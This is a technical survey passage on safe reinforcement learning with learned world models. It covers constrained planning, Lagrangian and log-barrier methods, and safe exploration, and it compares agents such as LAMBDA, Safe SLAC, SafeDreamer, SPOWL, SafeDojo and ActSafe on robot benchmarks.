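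A planner that puts feasibility first can also stay safe by doing nothing. In *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints*, Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026) built a navigation task in which an obstacle blocks a lane, so the robot must cross the obstacle or leave the lane to reach its goal. In 20 runs, Wen and Topcu's method never did either, and so never reached the goal. With penalty weights from 0.05 to 2, a penalised planner reached the goal in every run but also crossed the obstacle in every run. At a weight of 5, it reached the goal in only two runs and still crossed the obstacle in three. If avoiding the obstacle and staying in the lane are both real safety limits, the task has no safe solution and standing still is the right answer.

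In the second task, a robot pushes a T-shaped block towards a goal without entering an obstacle or leaving a lane. With the simulator's exact state and 1,200 sampled plans per round, the feasibility-first planner broke either rule in less than 0.5% of steps and moved the block almost as close to the goal as the penalised planner did. The penalised planner was in the obstacle for 20% of steps and outside the lane for 15%.

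In the image version, a world model predicted latent states, and small networks used them to estimate the probability of a violation. The feasibility-first planner again had almost no violations, but it left the block an average of 105 pixels from the goal. The penalised planner averaged 22 pixels but was in the obstacle for 35% of steps. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues link the stalling to a smaller search of 300 plans, which rarely found one that was both safe and useful. Errors in the learned models may also have contributed.

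### How the search finds the models' errors

A search for reward favours unsafe plans that the models wrongly accept, and CEM can amplify this from one round to the next. Suppose 200 of the 500 sampled plans are unsafe and the cost model misses 5% of them. If it raises no false alarms, 10 unsafe plans and 300 safe plans pass, so about 3% of the passing plans are unsafe. The planner then ranks these plans by reward. If the 10 unsafe plans earn the most because they cut through a hazard, they take 10 of the 12 elite places, or 83%.

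If the ten plans passed because of unrelated errors, the cost model will flag most similar plans in the next round, and the search may move away from them. If they all cross the same hazard and the cost model fails to detect it, the refitted distribution will produce hundreds more plans that cross it. Nearly all of these will pass, and each further round will concentrate the search on such plans.

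Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect in image-based world models, on tasks without a safety constraint. The planner minimised the predicted distance to a goal image, and they executed its current plan in the simulator after every round of CEM. On the Wall task, in which an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted distance to the goal kept falling throughout.

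To see why, they executed 50 candidate plans from a single round and compared the predicted results with the true ones. After 10 rounds, 85% of a predicted difference between two plans carried over to the real outcome. After 20 rounds only 44% did, and the rest was model error, which by then largely determined which plan the planner chose.

The cause on Wall was a fault in the training data, whose stored positions showed the agent moving half as far as it did in the images. The model learned this fault, but its validation loss was normal, so an ordinary accuracy check would have missed the problem. The model's predicted distance also separated failing plans from successful ones no better than chance.

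Not every planner has this problem. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8% of them. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on one simulated swing-up task, and suggests that a short horizon and replanning at every step kept them small. On Wall, an agent that stopped each search after 10 rounds and was allowed a second plan succeeded 88% of the time.

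Replanning is less effective at preventing safety violations. It corrects the robot's estimate of where it is, but if the cost model classifies a hazard as bare floor, the next plan will cross the hazard too. A violation may also be irreversible, in which case replanning afterwards is too late.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some policy above another when the true dynamics rank them the other way round. It proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable over large sets of policies, unless the model ranks all policies correctly or gives them all the same value. The theorem does not establish how serious such a mistake would be, or whether a planner that samples 500 plans would encounter one. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which a relaxed version of the problem cannot occur.

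### What a worst-case ensemble can catch

Taking the worst prediction over an ensemble works well against errors that members make independently. If each of four members independently misses 5% of the unsafe plans, all four miss the same plan with probability 0.05⁴, or about one in 160,000, so almost none of the 200 unsafe plans pass. But if half of each member's misses come from an error that all four share, five unsafe plans still pass. All five can become elites, and one is enough for the planner to return an unsafe plan.

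Liu and colleagues use an ensemble of dynamics models but only one cost model. If the dynamics models disagree about where the robot will be, checking the worst case across their predictions is likely to catch a path that enters a hazard the cost model can detect. If the cost model misses the hazard, all the paths look safe. Training several cost models would help with random errors, but not with systematic errors in the labels, such as those from an alarm that always sounds three steps late.

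Taking the worst case across the ensemble also increases false alarms. At the 2% rate in the earlier example, one model rejects about 15% of safe eight-step plans, while four members with independent errors reject 1 − 0.98³², or about 48%. This figure is lower when members share errors, but the ensemble then catches fewer of the hazards that a single model would miss.

Experiments suggest that ensemble members share much of their error. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examined an ensemble for robot dynamics whose members shared some layers. Training the members separately roughly halved the ensemble's overconfidence, but intervals that should have contained 68% of outcomes 100 steps ahead still contained only 15%. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found a similar problem in ensembles that score language models' answers. These ensembles reduced exploitation,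 especially when their members had been pretrained separately, but some failures remained because all the members made similar errors.

According to *Biased Dreams* (2026), researchers typically take agreement between latent dynamics models as evidence that the models match the real environment. This assumption is safest where the robot has plenty of data. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with prediction error in situations typical of the task policy, but only 0.03 when the actions were random. A planner seeking reward can easily reach situations unlike its training data, where disagreement is a poor warning of model error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) gives the general reason: disagreement measures only the part of the error that differs between ensemble members.

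On Wall, Tian and colleagues raised the success rate from 39% to 61% by penalising disagreement among five models. Correcting the faulty positions raised it to 82%. Without correcting the data, they reached 76% with a small extra network that estimates, from each pair of consecutive predicted states, the total of the actions between them. The planner penalises a plan if this estimate differs from the total of the actions planned between those states. This check can expose predicted movements that the planned actions would not produce, but not a hazard that the cost model treats as floor, because the predicted movement across it may be perfectly accurate.

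## Training a policy with a learned model

Planning requires a new search at every step and only considers outcomes within its horizon. A robot can also use its learned model to train a policy network, which then picks each action directly from the latent state. This training has to balance reward against the safety constraint, and most image-based agents do so with a Lagrange multiplier.

### An adjustable weight on cost

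Let J(π) be a policy's expected total reward and J_c(π) its expected total cost. The Lagrangian method solves

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

If a policy exceeds the budget, J_c − d is positive, and increasing λ lowers the whole expression without limit. Such a policy can never be the answer. If a policy meets the budget, the minimum is at λ = 0 and only the reward remains. In practice, an algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and updating λ:

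λ ← max(0, λ + μ(J_c − d))

Here μ is a step size. With d = 25, μ = 0.01 and a starting λ of 0, an episode cost of 60 raises λ to 0.01 × 35 = 0.35. If the next episode costs 20, λ falls by 0.05 to 0.30. Six more episodes with a cost of 20 would bring λ back to zero.

A fixed penalty keeps λ constant. Suppose the best policy with an expected cost of C earns a reward of 2√C. Training then maximises 2√C − λC, which gives C = 1/λ². A penalty of 0.1 produces a cost of 100, 0.2 produces 25, and 0.5 produces 4. If the designer later doubles every reward, the cost at a penalty of 0.2 rises from 25 to 100. An adjustable weight would rise to 0.4, because the cost stays above the budget of 25 until it does.

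Someone still has to choose μ. If the policy in this example adapted fully after every update, small swings of the cost around 25 would grow with μ = 0.01 and die out with μ = 0.005. But a smaller μ leaves the robot over budget for longer.

### When the cost estimate is wrong

A safety critic can estimate J_c for the multiplier update without new real episodes, but any constant error in the estimate carries over to the policy's true cost. If the budget is 25 and the estimate is always 10 too low, the multiplier stops changing when the estimate is 25, and the true cost settles at 35. Further training doesn't correct this, because the estimate already meets the budget.

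Discounting causes a similar error. With a discount of 0.995 per step, a violation 200 steps ahead counts for only 37% of an immediate one. If a robot spends 25 of its 1,000 steps in hazards, spread evenly over the episode, the critic's correct estimate at the start is

0.025 × (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.995) ≈ 5

This policy looks very safe compared with a budget of 25. The multiplier would not start to rise until the robot spent about 126 steps per episode in hazards. The designer could lower the budget to 5, but that works only if the violations are spread evenly over the episode. If all 25 violations come at the start, the critic's estimate is about 24.

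### Practising in several sampled models

LAMBDA (Lagrangian model-based agent), the image-based agent of As and colleagues, makes 100 training updates after each real episode of 1,000 steps. Each update trains the world model on 32 recorded sequences of 50 steps. Five sampled versions of the world model then each generate a 15-step imagined sequence from each of the 1,600 recorded states. One real episode therefore leads to 100 × 1,600 × 15 × 5 = 12 million imagined steps.

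The policy chooses the actions in these sequences. The reward and cost heads score the imagined states, and two critics estimate the reward and cost that would follow. Because all of these parts are neural networks, the agent can calculate how a small change in an action would change the predicted reward and cost, and adjust the policy accordingly. The real alarm provides no gradient, so the agent uses the cost head's gradient instead, which is only as accurate as the model.

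For each starting state, LAMBDA uses the highest of the five reward estimates and, separately, the highest of the five cost estimates. Suppose the models predict rewards of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 14 for some behaviour, and costs of 12, 15, 18, 22 and 31. LAMBDA uses 14 and 31 rather than the averages, 10.4 and 19.6. A cost of 31 exceeds a budget of 25, although the average cost would meet it. The high reward estimate encourages the policy to try behaviour that might turn out well, while the high cost estimate discourages behaviour that might be dangerous.

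This approach assumes the true dynamics are among the plausible models. If all five sampled models miss the same hazard, even the highest cost estimate is too low. The highest estimate can also be too high, because each model generates only one random sequence per starting state. Even with perfect models, a violation with a 20% probability will appear in at least one of five sequences 67% of the time. As and colleagues also give unsafe examples extra weight when they train the cost head, which tends to raise its predictions further.

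LAMBDA updates its policy with an augmented Lagrangian. If Δ stands for J_c − d, it subtracts from the reward

λΔ + μΔ²/2 when λ + μΔ ≥ 0, and −λ²/2μ otherwise

In the first case, the gradient of this term is the gradient of the cost multiplied by λ + μΔ, the next value of λ. With λ = 0.30, μ = 0.01 and a cost of 60, the policy update immediately gives cost a weight of 0.65, while the plain method would still use 0.30. In the second case, the term has no gradient, so the policy trains on reward alone. Because μ never decreases, an excess late in training brings at least as strong a correction as the same excess early on. For new tasks, As and colleagues recommend first tuning the starting values of λ and μ and the factor that controls μ's growth.

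### What LAMBDA achieved from images

As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on the six SG6 tasks, using images of 64 × 64 pixels and five random seeds. They measured the final reward and cost in ten evaluation episodes without further learning. The last column shows the average number of violating steps per 1,000 training steps, the length of one episode.

| Task | Training steps | Reward | Final cost | Cost in training |
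|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1 million | 18.8 | 11.2 | 34 |
| PointGoal2 | 1 million | 13.3 | 9.1 | 43 |
| CarGoal1 | 1 million | 16.7 | 23.1 | 36 |
| PointButton1 | 2 million | 5.4 | 21.7 | 38 |
| PointPush1 | 2 million | 0.3 | 21.4 | 17 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 2 million | 5.9 | 11.4 | 46 |

The final cost is below 25 in all six tasks. The update rule alone did not guarantee this for the undiscounted cost, because the critic that sets λ uses a discount factor of 0.995. During training, the average cost exceeded 25 in every task except PointPush1, where the agent failed to learn the task because the box hid the goal.

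The baselines were model-free methods that used sensor readings instead of images and trained for 10 million steps, or 100 million on DoggoGoal1. The comparison is uneven because LAMBDA had harder inputs and much less data. Constrained Policy Optimization exceeded the budget in all six tasks. Two methods with a Lagrange multiplier met or nearly met the budget in four tasks, but earned less reward than LAMBDA in all of those except PointPush1.

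LAMBDA's average reward relative to an unconstrained agent is 1.53, compared with 0.70 for Constrained Policy Optimization. This lead comes entirely from DoggoGoal1, where LAMBDA scored 5.4 and every baseline scored below zero. On the other five tasks, LAMBDA averages 0.75, while Constrained Policy Optimization averages 0.98 but exceeds the safety budget.

LAMBDA was not clearly safer per step of training. Its violation rate was on average 47% of the unconstrained agent's, compared with 40% and 41% for the two Lagrangian methods. This measure favours the Lagrangian methods because their longer runs dilute the violations of early training. LAMBDA's advantage is that it trains for fewer steps. On PointGoal1, its rate amounts to about 34,000 violating steps in total, compared with about 285,000 for the better Lagrangian method.

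Removing the safety term from LAMBDA's policy update did not raise its reward on PointGoal1, CarGoal1 or PointButton1, so the constraint reduced reward little on those tasks. In another test, the agent averaged over the five models instead of taking the highest reward and cost estimates. This version was generally less safe and earned less reward, and it failed to learn PointButton1. Because both kinds of estimate changed at once, the test can't show which change mattered.

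### The 2020 planner on the same world model

As and colleagues also compared LAMBDA with an agent that kept its world model but replaced the trained policy with Liu and colleagues' planner. Both agents used images, so they differed only in how they chose actions. LAMBDA performed considerably better.

They attribute the difference to the planner's lack of a long-term critic. When no goal was in view, the planner failed to find one, while LAMBDA typically turned until a goal appeared. Turning may bring no reward within a short plan, but a critic can learn that facing a goal is worth more than facing a wall.

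Replacing the policy removed both the network and the critics, so this test alone does not prove that the critics made the difference. In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) gave a similar planner the real simulator instead of a learned model, and it still struggled to stay safe among the moving obstacles of PointButton1. Model error can't explain that failure, which they too attribute to the short horizon and the missing safety critic.

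### Setting the weight from real episodes

Safe SLAC, the agent of Hogewind and colleagues, uses its world model to infer the latent state but not to generate imagined sequences. Its critics learn from recorded steps, and the safety critic discounts later costs by a factor of 0.995 per step. The policy is trained to minimise λ times the estimated cost, minus the estimated reward. The objective also includes a bonus for varied actions, which keeps the policy exploring.

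Hogewind and colleagues found that when they used the safety critic to set the multiplier λ, its bias prevented the agent from learning a safe policy, and standard remedies for biased critics did not help. They suspect that the bias comes from the robot's limited view, training data from older policies, and a critic that learns from one step at a time. Safe SLAC therefore updates λ from the undiscounted cost of each real training episode.

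Using real costs prevents the low estimate and the discount from distorting the update of λ, but policy updates still use the biased critic to estimate the cost of actions. The multiplier also rises only after the robot has exceeded its budget in a real episode, whereas LAMBDA's can rise after an imagined one. Nothing limits the cost during the 60,000 random steps before policy training, which equal 60 full episodes.

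On SG6, with three seeds per task, Safe SLAC learned a safe policy in every task except DoggoGoal1. It achieved higher reward than LAMBDA on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1. On PointGoal2 its reward was slightly lower after a million steps, but it matched LAMBDA with about 40% more data and then kept improving. Hogewind and colleagues argue that LAMBDA's pessimism leaves part of the cost budget unused. LAMBDA's final cost of 9.1 on PointGoal2 is consistent with this.

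On DoggoGoal1, Safe SLAC earned far more reward than the other agents but slightly exceeded the budget. Raising the multiplier's learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 6 × 10⁻⁶ made the policy much safer but lowered its reward, so the agent is sensitive to a setting that has no obvious correct value. The paper gives the default rate as 2 × 10⁻⁶ in the text but 2 × 10⁻⁴ in the table of settings. The multiplier λ starts at 0.02, and after an episode that exceeds the budget by 35, one update raises it by 0.00007 at the first rate and by 0.007 at the second. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to check the code.

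Safe SLAC's comparison with LAMBDA is fairer than its comparison with the sensor-based baselines, because both agents learned from images on the same tasks with the same budget. However, Hogewind and colleagues took LAMBDA's scores from its own paper instead of rerunning it, and used three seeds where LAMBDA had five. Their longer PointGoal2 run also used twice as much data.

### From a budget of 25 to nearly zero

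A cost of 25 per episode would be far too high for many real robots, and SafeDreamer is designed to bring it close to zero. It builds on DreamerV3, a newer version of the agent design behind LAMBDA. Huang and colleagues tested three variants, whose names use the abbreviations OSRP (online safety-reward planning) and BSRP (background safety-reward planning).

| Variant | How it chooses actions | How cost affects the choice |
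|---|---|---|
| OSRP | Plans at every step | It ranks the plans within budget by reward |
| OSRP-Lag | Plans at every step | It ranks the plans within budget by reward minus λ times long-term cost |
| BSRP-Lag | Uses a trained policy | It trains the policy on 15-step imagined sequences with an augmented Lagrangian |

The two planning variants use the constrained cross-entropy method and add the critics that the 2020 planner lacked. They also include sequences proposed by a policy trained only for reward, which speeds up the search.

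These variants check whether a plan meets the budget by multiplying its average predicted cost per step by the episode length, without using the safety critic. For a 15-step plan with one certain violation, the result is about 67 per 1,000-step episode, well above a budget of 25. This check avoids the critic's bias but doesn't include costs after the plan ends. OSRP-Lag adds the critic's long-term estimate when it ranks the plans that pass, so errors in the cost model and in the critic can partly offset each other.

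Like Safe SLAC, OSRP-Lag sets λ from real episode costs, but it uses a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) rule from control engineering. The plain update only accumulates past excesses over the budget, so λ stays high for some time after the cost has fallen. The PID rule also responds to the current excess and to how fast the cost is changing, so the cost swings less around the budget.

Huang and colleagues used five image-based tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, and ran each five times for 2 million steps. BSRP-Lag earned about as much reward as LAMBDA and incurred 94.3% less cost. The robot starts each episode in a safe place and could achieve zero cost by never moving, so the low cost is impressive only because the reward stayed high.

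LAMBDA had the same inputs and amount of data as SafeDreamer in this comparison, but SafeDreamer has a newer world model, so it is unclear how much of the reduction in cost comes from the way SafeDreamer treats cost. In further tests, removing or changing the image reconstruction loss and changing the size of the latent state greatly affected how well SafeDreamer reduced cost, so the world model probably accounts for some of the reduction.

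Planning with OSRP achieved higher reward than the policy trained by BSRP-Lag among the moving obstacles of PointButton1. On PointPush1, BSRP-Lag learned to push the box quickly by wedging the robot's head into a gap in it, which the planning variants had difficulty discovering. Huang and colleagues suggest that the planners sampled plans that were too few and too short to find such a precise manoeuvre.

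### Choosing between the plan and the policy

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) presents SPOWL, an agent that combines a planner and a policy. SPOWL trains the policy with an augmented Lagrangian and makes three-step plans. It takes a plan's first action only if the critics estimate that this action will yield at least as much reward as the policy's action, with no higher safety cost. Otherwise, it takes the policy's action. More than 60% of its actions came from plans.

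SPOWL doesn't use a fixed cost limit for plans, because Latyshev and colleagues found that fixed limits worked badly. Early in training the policy is unsafe, so a long-term critic predicts high costs for nearly every plan. A strict limit then rejects almost all of them and learning stalls, while a loose one allows many violations. If the agent ignores the critic and counts only the violations predicted within the plan, it reacts too late. Even a limit of one violation per three-step plan could allow about 70 in a 200-step episode.

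SPOWL samples several plans from its current policy and averages their predicted reward and cost. A new plan has to match or improve on both averages. The cost limit therefore becomes stricter as the policy becomes safer, without a manually set schedule.

Latyshev and colleagues trained SPOWL and SafeDreamer for 5 million steps on the same tasks:

| Task | SPOWL reward | SPOWL cost | SafeDreamer reward | SafeDreamer cost |
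|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 26.9 | 1.5 | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.7 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 0 |
| PointPush1 | 18.7 | 1.8 | 12.5 | 7.3 |
| PointButton1 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| CarGoal1 | 31.3 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 0 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 19.0 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0 |

SPOWL earned more reward than SafeDreamer on all six tasks. SafeDreamer had the lower cost on four of them, partly because it achieved so little. Both agents received the same number of steps and the same inputs, which were lidar and body sensors. SafeDreamer's main results come from images, and SPOWL has no image version, so these results do not show that SPOWL would beat SafeDreamer when learning from images.

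An agent can violate the constraint during training and still end with costs near zero. On these tasks, SPOWL averaged 10 to 29 violating steps per 1,000 during training, and SafeDreamer averaged 7 to 26. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that violations may occur early in training, before the agent has found a good policy.

SPOWL averages the estimates of five safety critics. In tests, training the critics on the highest estimate made the predicted costs too high and the policies worse, while training on the lowest led to dangerous violations. LAMBDA may also overestimate costs and learn worse policies, because it trains its critics on the highest estimates from its sampled models. A critic's training target includes its own estimates for later states, so one overestimate can lead to another.

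### Robot policies trained in a video model

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the Lagrangian method to a vision-language-action model, a 7-billion-parameter network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The world model is a video generator with 14 billion parameters. For every eight movement commands, it predicts the next eight camera frames. One small network estimates from each frame whether the task has succeeded. Another estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each of the eight steps, using the video model's current latent state and the proposed commands.

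Training has no critics. From the same starting image, the policy proposes 16 action sequences, and the video model plays them out. The algorithm calculates each sequence's average success score r and a collision cost c, and gives the sequence a score of

(r − mean of r) / (spread of r) − λ(c − mean of c) / (spread of c)

where the means and spreads are those of the group. It then makes the actions in above-average sequences more likely. The multiplier follows the usual update with a step size of 0.05 and a budget of 0.2.

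That budget applies to the collision cost c, which is the average of the 16 highest collision probabilities in the sequence, not to the total cost. A sequence in which collision is certain at three steps and impossible at the rest has c = 3/16 ≈ 0.19, which is within budget. At the chosen checkpoint the average c was 0.10, but the paper acknowledges that this does not show that the policy meets the original constraint when deployed.

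The method also needs violations to learn. For each suite of four tasks, it trains the world model and collision network on 1,500 simulated recordings, half of which contain a collision. The policy starts from collision-free demonstrations and then trains entirely in the video model, which adds no real or simulated collisions. By comparison, SafeVLA, a model-free method that also uses a cost constraint, accumulated 4,282 unsafe sequences while training one policy.

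In the simulated test, SafeLIBERO, a robot arm moves household objects past obstacles. In Level I, the obstacles are near the target object, as in training, and in Level II they are further away along the arm's path. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the arm finished the task without touching an obstacle.

| Method | Level I | Level II | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 39.0 | 43.4 | 10 |
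| WMPO (world model, no safety constraint) | 44.9 | 46.1 | 18 |
| SafeVLA (constraint, no world model) | 45.0 | 49.5 | 36 |
| SafeDojo | 53.3 | 49.6 | 70 |

All four start from the same policy, and the trained methods had the same number of policy updates, so the comparison is fairly even. On Level II, the lead over SafeVLA is 0.12 percentage points. The scores are consistent with 50 trials on each of 16 tasks, which would make the difference a single trial.

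On Level I, SafeDojo's substantial lead comes mostly from finishing more tasks. Averaged over the 16 tasks, it avoided all collisions in 73% of trials, compared with 71% for SafeVLA. SafeDojo still hit an obstacle in more than a quarter of trials, far from the near-zero costs reported for small simulated robots.

The evidence here that adjusting the weight λ helps is weak. In a test on one task, fixing λ lowered the safe success rate only from 48% to 46% and raised the overall success rate from 60% to 68%. The starting value of λ mattered much more. Safe success was 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. Training has only 20 to 100 policy updates, and an average cost of 0.4 would raise λ by 0.01 in each, so λ can stay close to a poor starting value for much of training.

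The real-robot results cover five tasks, with ten trials per method on each. Before these trials, the system received another 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no recordings of real collisions. SafeDojo finished 38 of the 50 trials, 35 of them without touching the obstacle, while SafeVLA finished 18 without contact. Fifty trials are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap is large. Training in the video model required no collisions on the real robot.

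## Collecting data without breaking the constraint

An agent that meets its budget when training ends may have exceeded it on average during training, as LAMBDA did on five of the six SG6 tasks. If the Lagrange multiplier starts too low, the penalty for hitting hazards is weak at first, so the agent starts over budget and comes down towards it as training continues.

Safe exploration instead requires J_c(πₙ) ≤ d for the policy πₙ used in every training episode n. An agent can achieve this by starting from a known safe policy and changing it only as far as the data justify. Alternatively, it can do its risky learning from old recordings or in a simulator rather than on the real robot.

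### Growing a safe region with Gaussian processes

Safe Bayesian optimisation treats the policy as a short list of adjustable numbers, such as the gains of a controller. It fits Gaussian processes to the measured rewards and costs as functions of those numbers, and tries only settings whose cost is within the limit even at the top of its confidence interval. Suppose the limit is 25 and the model predicts a cost of 18 ± 5 for a gain of 3 and 22 ± 9 for a gain of 4. The algorithm can try 3 but not 4. Measuring the cost at 3 might narrow the prediction for 4 to 22 ± 2, and the algorithm could then try 4.

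*Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes these methods as provably safe and able to find the global optimum. But the number of experiments they need can grow exponentially with the number of settings, so they suit a controller with a few gains better than a neural network.

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) models the dynamics instead. It defines safety through the region of attraction, a set of states that the system never leaves under the current policy and from which it eventually reaches a target state. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) had shown how to learn such a region by experiment while staying inside it with high probability. The 2017 method also improves the policy as the region grows.

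Their test uses a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like height in a bowl. If v falls at every step from every state with v ≤ c, those states form a region of attraction. Suppose v is 2 at some state and the Gaussian process predicts 1.7 ± 0.4 for the next step. Then v could rise to 2.1, so the algorithm can't yet include this state. If further data narrow the prediction to 1.7 ± 0.2, v must fall to 1.9 or less, and the state passes. The algorithm checks a grid of states this way, with an extra margin for the gaps between them.

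To collect data, the method chooses the state and action with the most uncertain outcome among those sure to keep the system inside the region. The current policy serves as a backup near the edge. With high probability, the idealised algorithm never leaves the true region. After a finite number of measurements, it has explored at least as much as a comparison algorithm that knew the effect of each safe action on v to a chosen accuracy.

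Berkenkamp and colleagues tested a practical version on a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to recover from large angles. The initial model assumed too little mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, a small neural network controlled the pendulum much better and over a larger region, and the pendulum never fell.

This version no longer has the exploration guarantee. The experiment also used confidence intervals that hold for each state separately, whereas the theorem requires them to hold for all states at once. The grid would also be hard to extend beyond the pendulum's two state variables, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables.

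### ActSafe: exploring within a set of safe policies

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), in *ACTSAFE*, extended this idea to whole policies and episodes. Their method, ActSafe, starts from a set of policies that meet the budget. It keeps a set of plausible dynamics models and judges each policy π by its highest expected cost under any of them, Pₙ(π). This is the pessimistic part of the method. A new policy π joins the safe set if some policy π′ already in it satisfies

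Pₙ(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d

where D is an upper bound on how much more π could cost than π′, based on how much their actions differ. Suppose π′ has a worst-case cost of 15 and D is 12. The sum is 27, so π stays out under a budget of 25. If more data about π′ lower its worst-case cost to 10, the sum falls to 22 and π joins. The robot has therefore learned that π is safe without running it.

ActSafe explores before it pursues reward, because an agent that only sought reward might keep repeating the best policy in its initial set of safe policies and never gather the data needed to add a better one to that set. For a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe runs the safe policy whose predicted path has the greatest total model uncertainty.

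#### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantees rest on several assumptions:

- At least one known policy meets the budget.
- The dynamics are smooth enough for the Gaussian process, with a known bound on their complexity, and the noise is Gaussian with the same variance everywhere.
- The agent knows the cost function, which changes gradually with the state and action.
- The agent observes the full state.

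Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy in every episode has an expected cost of at most d. After enough episodes, ActSafe also returns a policy whose reward is within ε of the best reachable in H expansions of the safe set. A better policy may exist outside that reachable set.

The wheeled robot would not meet these conditions even if it could observe its full state, because its cost function is unknown and a 0/1 alarm jumps at a hazard's edge instead of changing gradually.

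The bounds are also far too loose to use as a schedule, because the required number of episodes grows with the sixth power of the episode length, a factor of 10¹⁸ for 1,000 steps. D is similarly conservative. With 1,000-step episodes and a known policy whose worst-case cost is 5, a new policy qualifies only if its actions shift the next state by an average of at most about 0.00002 noise standard deviations per step.

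The practical version drops D and accepts any policy whose worst-case cost is within budget. A policy very different from every known safe policy could now qualify, so it does not follow from the definitions that the new set is a subset of the original one, although As and colleagues describe it that way. Accepted policies are still safe if the true dynamics are among the plausible models, because the worst-case cost is then at least as high as the true cost.

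ActSafe tested its Gaussian-process version on a simulated pendulum and a pole on a cart, with ten exploration episodes each. This version never violated the constraints, but a variant without pessimism did, as did OPAX, a method that explores without regard to safety. ActSafe's caution lowered its reward when it later had to swing the pole up. Even this implementation only approximates the theory, because it takes the worst case over a sample of predicted paths and uses a large penalty in place of a strict constraint.

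#### What changes with images

For images, ActSafe replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of recurrent state-space models, the type of latent world model that LAMBDA uses. It estimates the worst-case cost by adding a fixed multiple of the ensemble's disagreement to the predicted cost at each step. If a policy has a predicted cost of 18 and a total disagreement of 10, the estimate is within budget at 23 with a multiple of 0.5, but over budget at 28 with a multiple of 1. As and colleagues cite a proof that a suitable multiple makes the estimate pessimistic, but they choose the multiple by tuning.

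| | Gaussian-process theory | Neural world model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A known safe policy | 200,000 steps of training that may be unsafe |
| Model uncertainty | Bounds contain the true dynamics with high probability | Ensemble disagreement, with no such guarantee |
| Cost during learning | Expected cost within d in every episode, with high probability | No guarantee |
| Final reward | Within ε of the best reachable policy after finitely many episodes | No guarantee |

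As and colleagues consider it impractical to ensure safety with a randomly initialised network and no other prior knowledge, so they allow a warm-up of 200 episodes in which the agent may break the constraint. The warm-up is only 4% of the 5 million training steps, but it could still do a lot of damage. It would contain 6,800 violating steps if the robot spent 34 steps per episode in hazards, which is LAMBDA's training average on PointGoal1.

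After the same warm-up, ActSafe had far fewer violations than LAMBDA, Constrained Policy Optimization and BSRP-Lag (the SafeDreamer variant with a trained policy) on three Safety Gym tasks with the Point robot. The experiment used a budget of 25 and ten random seeds. ActSafe earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. BSRP-Lag generally did worse than both on cost and reward, although the SafeDreamer paper reports 94.3% less cost than LAMBDA. The ActSafe experiments used a different version of Safety Gym and the same ratio of training updates to robot steps for each method, and either difference might explain the conflicting results.

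Seeking uncertainty helped most when rewards were rare. On sparse-reward versions of the three tasks, ActSafe earned much more reward than an agent that pursued only reward, and it broke the constraint only once. In a cart-pole task, it learned the dynamics well enough to find a good policy after 1 million steps of exploration, whereas OPAX needed 1.25 million. According to As and colleagues, ActSafe needed fewer steps because it had a smaller space to explore, so a safety constraint can sometimes speed up learning.

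### Log barriers

ActSafe's image version also relies on an optimiser that keeps the policy some distance below the budget. Instead of adjusting a multiplier after a violation, it maximises

B(π) = J(π) + η log(d − J_c(π))

where η is a small positive number. As the cost approaches d, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity. The derivative of log(d − J_c) is −∇J_c / (d − J_c), so the gradient is

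∇B = ∇J − [η / (d − J_c)] ∇J_c

This has the same form as the Lagrangian gradient, with η / (d − J_c) in place of the multiplier λ. With d = 25, the weight on cost is η/5 at a cost of 20, η at 24 and 10η at 24.9. This weight rises before the policy reaches the limit, whereas λ rises only after the policy exceeds it.

The barrier lowers the reward somewhat. In the earlier example, a policy with an expected cost of C earned a reward of 2√C, so the best reward within the budget was 10. With η = 1, the barrier's optimum has a cost of about 20.5 and a reward of 9.05. With η = 0.1, the cost is 24.5 and the reward is 9.90. A smaller η uses more of the budget but leaves a smaller margin for error.

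#### Keeping each step inside the budget

The barrier alone can't ensure safety, because a large update could jump straight past the limit. LB-SGD, the algorithm in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore limits the length of each step to

α / (2|θ| + √(αM))

where α is the remaining margin, θ is the slope of the constraint along the step, and M is a known bound on how fast that slope can change. Suppose the cost is 20, so α is 5, with θ = 2 and M = 0.2. The longest permitted step is 5 / (4 + 1) = 1, and it can raise the cost by at most 2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1²/2 = 2.1. The new cost is at most 22.1. In general, a step can use up no more than half of the remaining margin, so the cost never reaches the limit.

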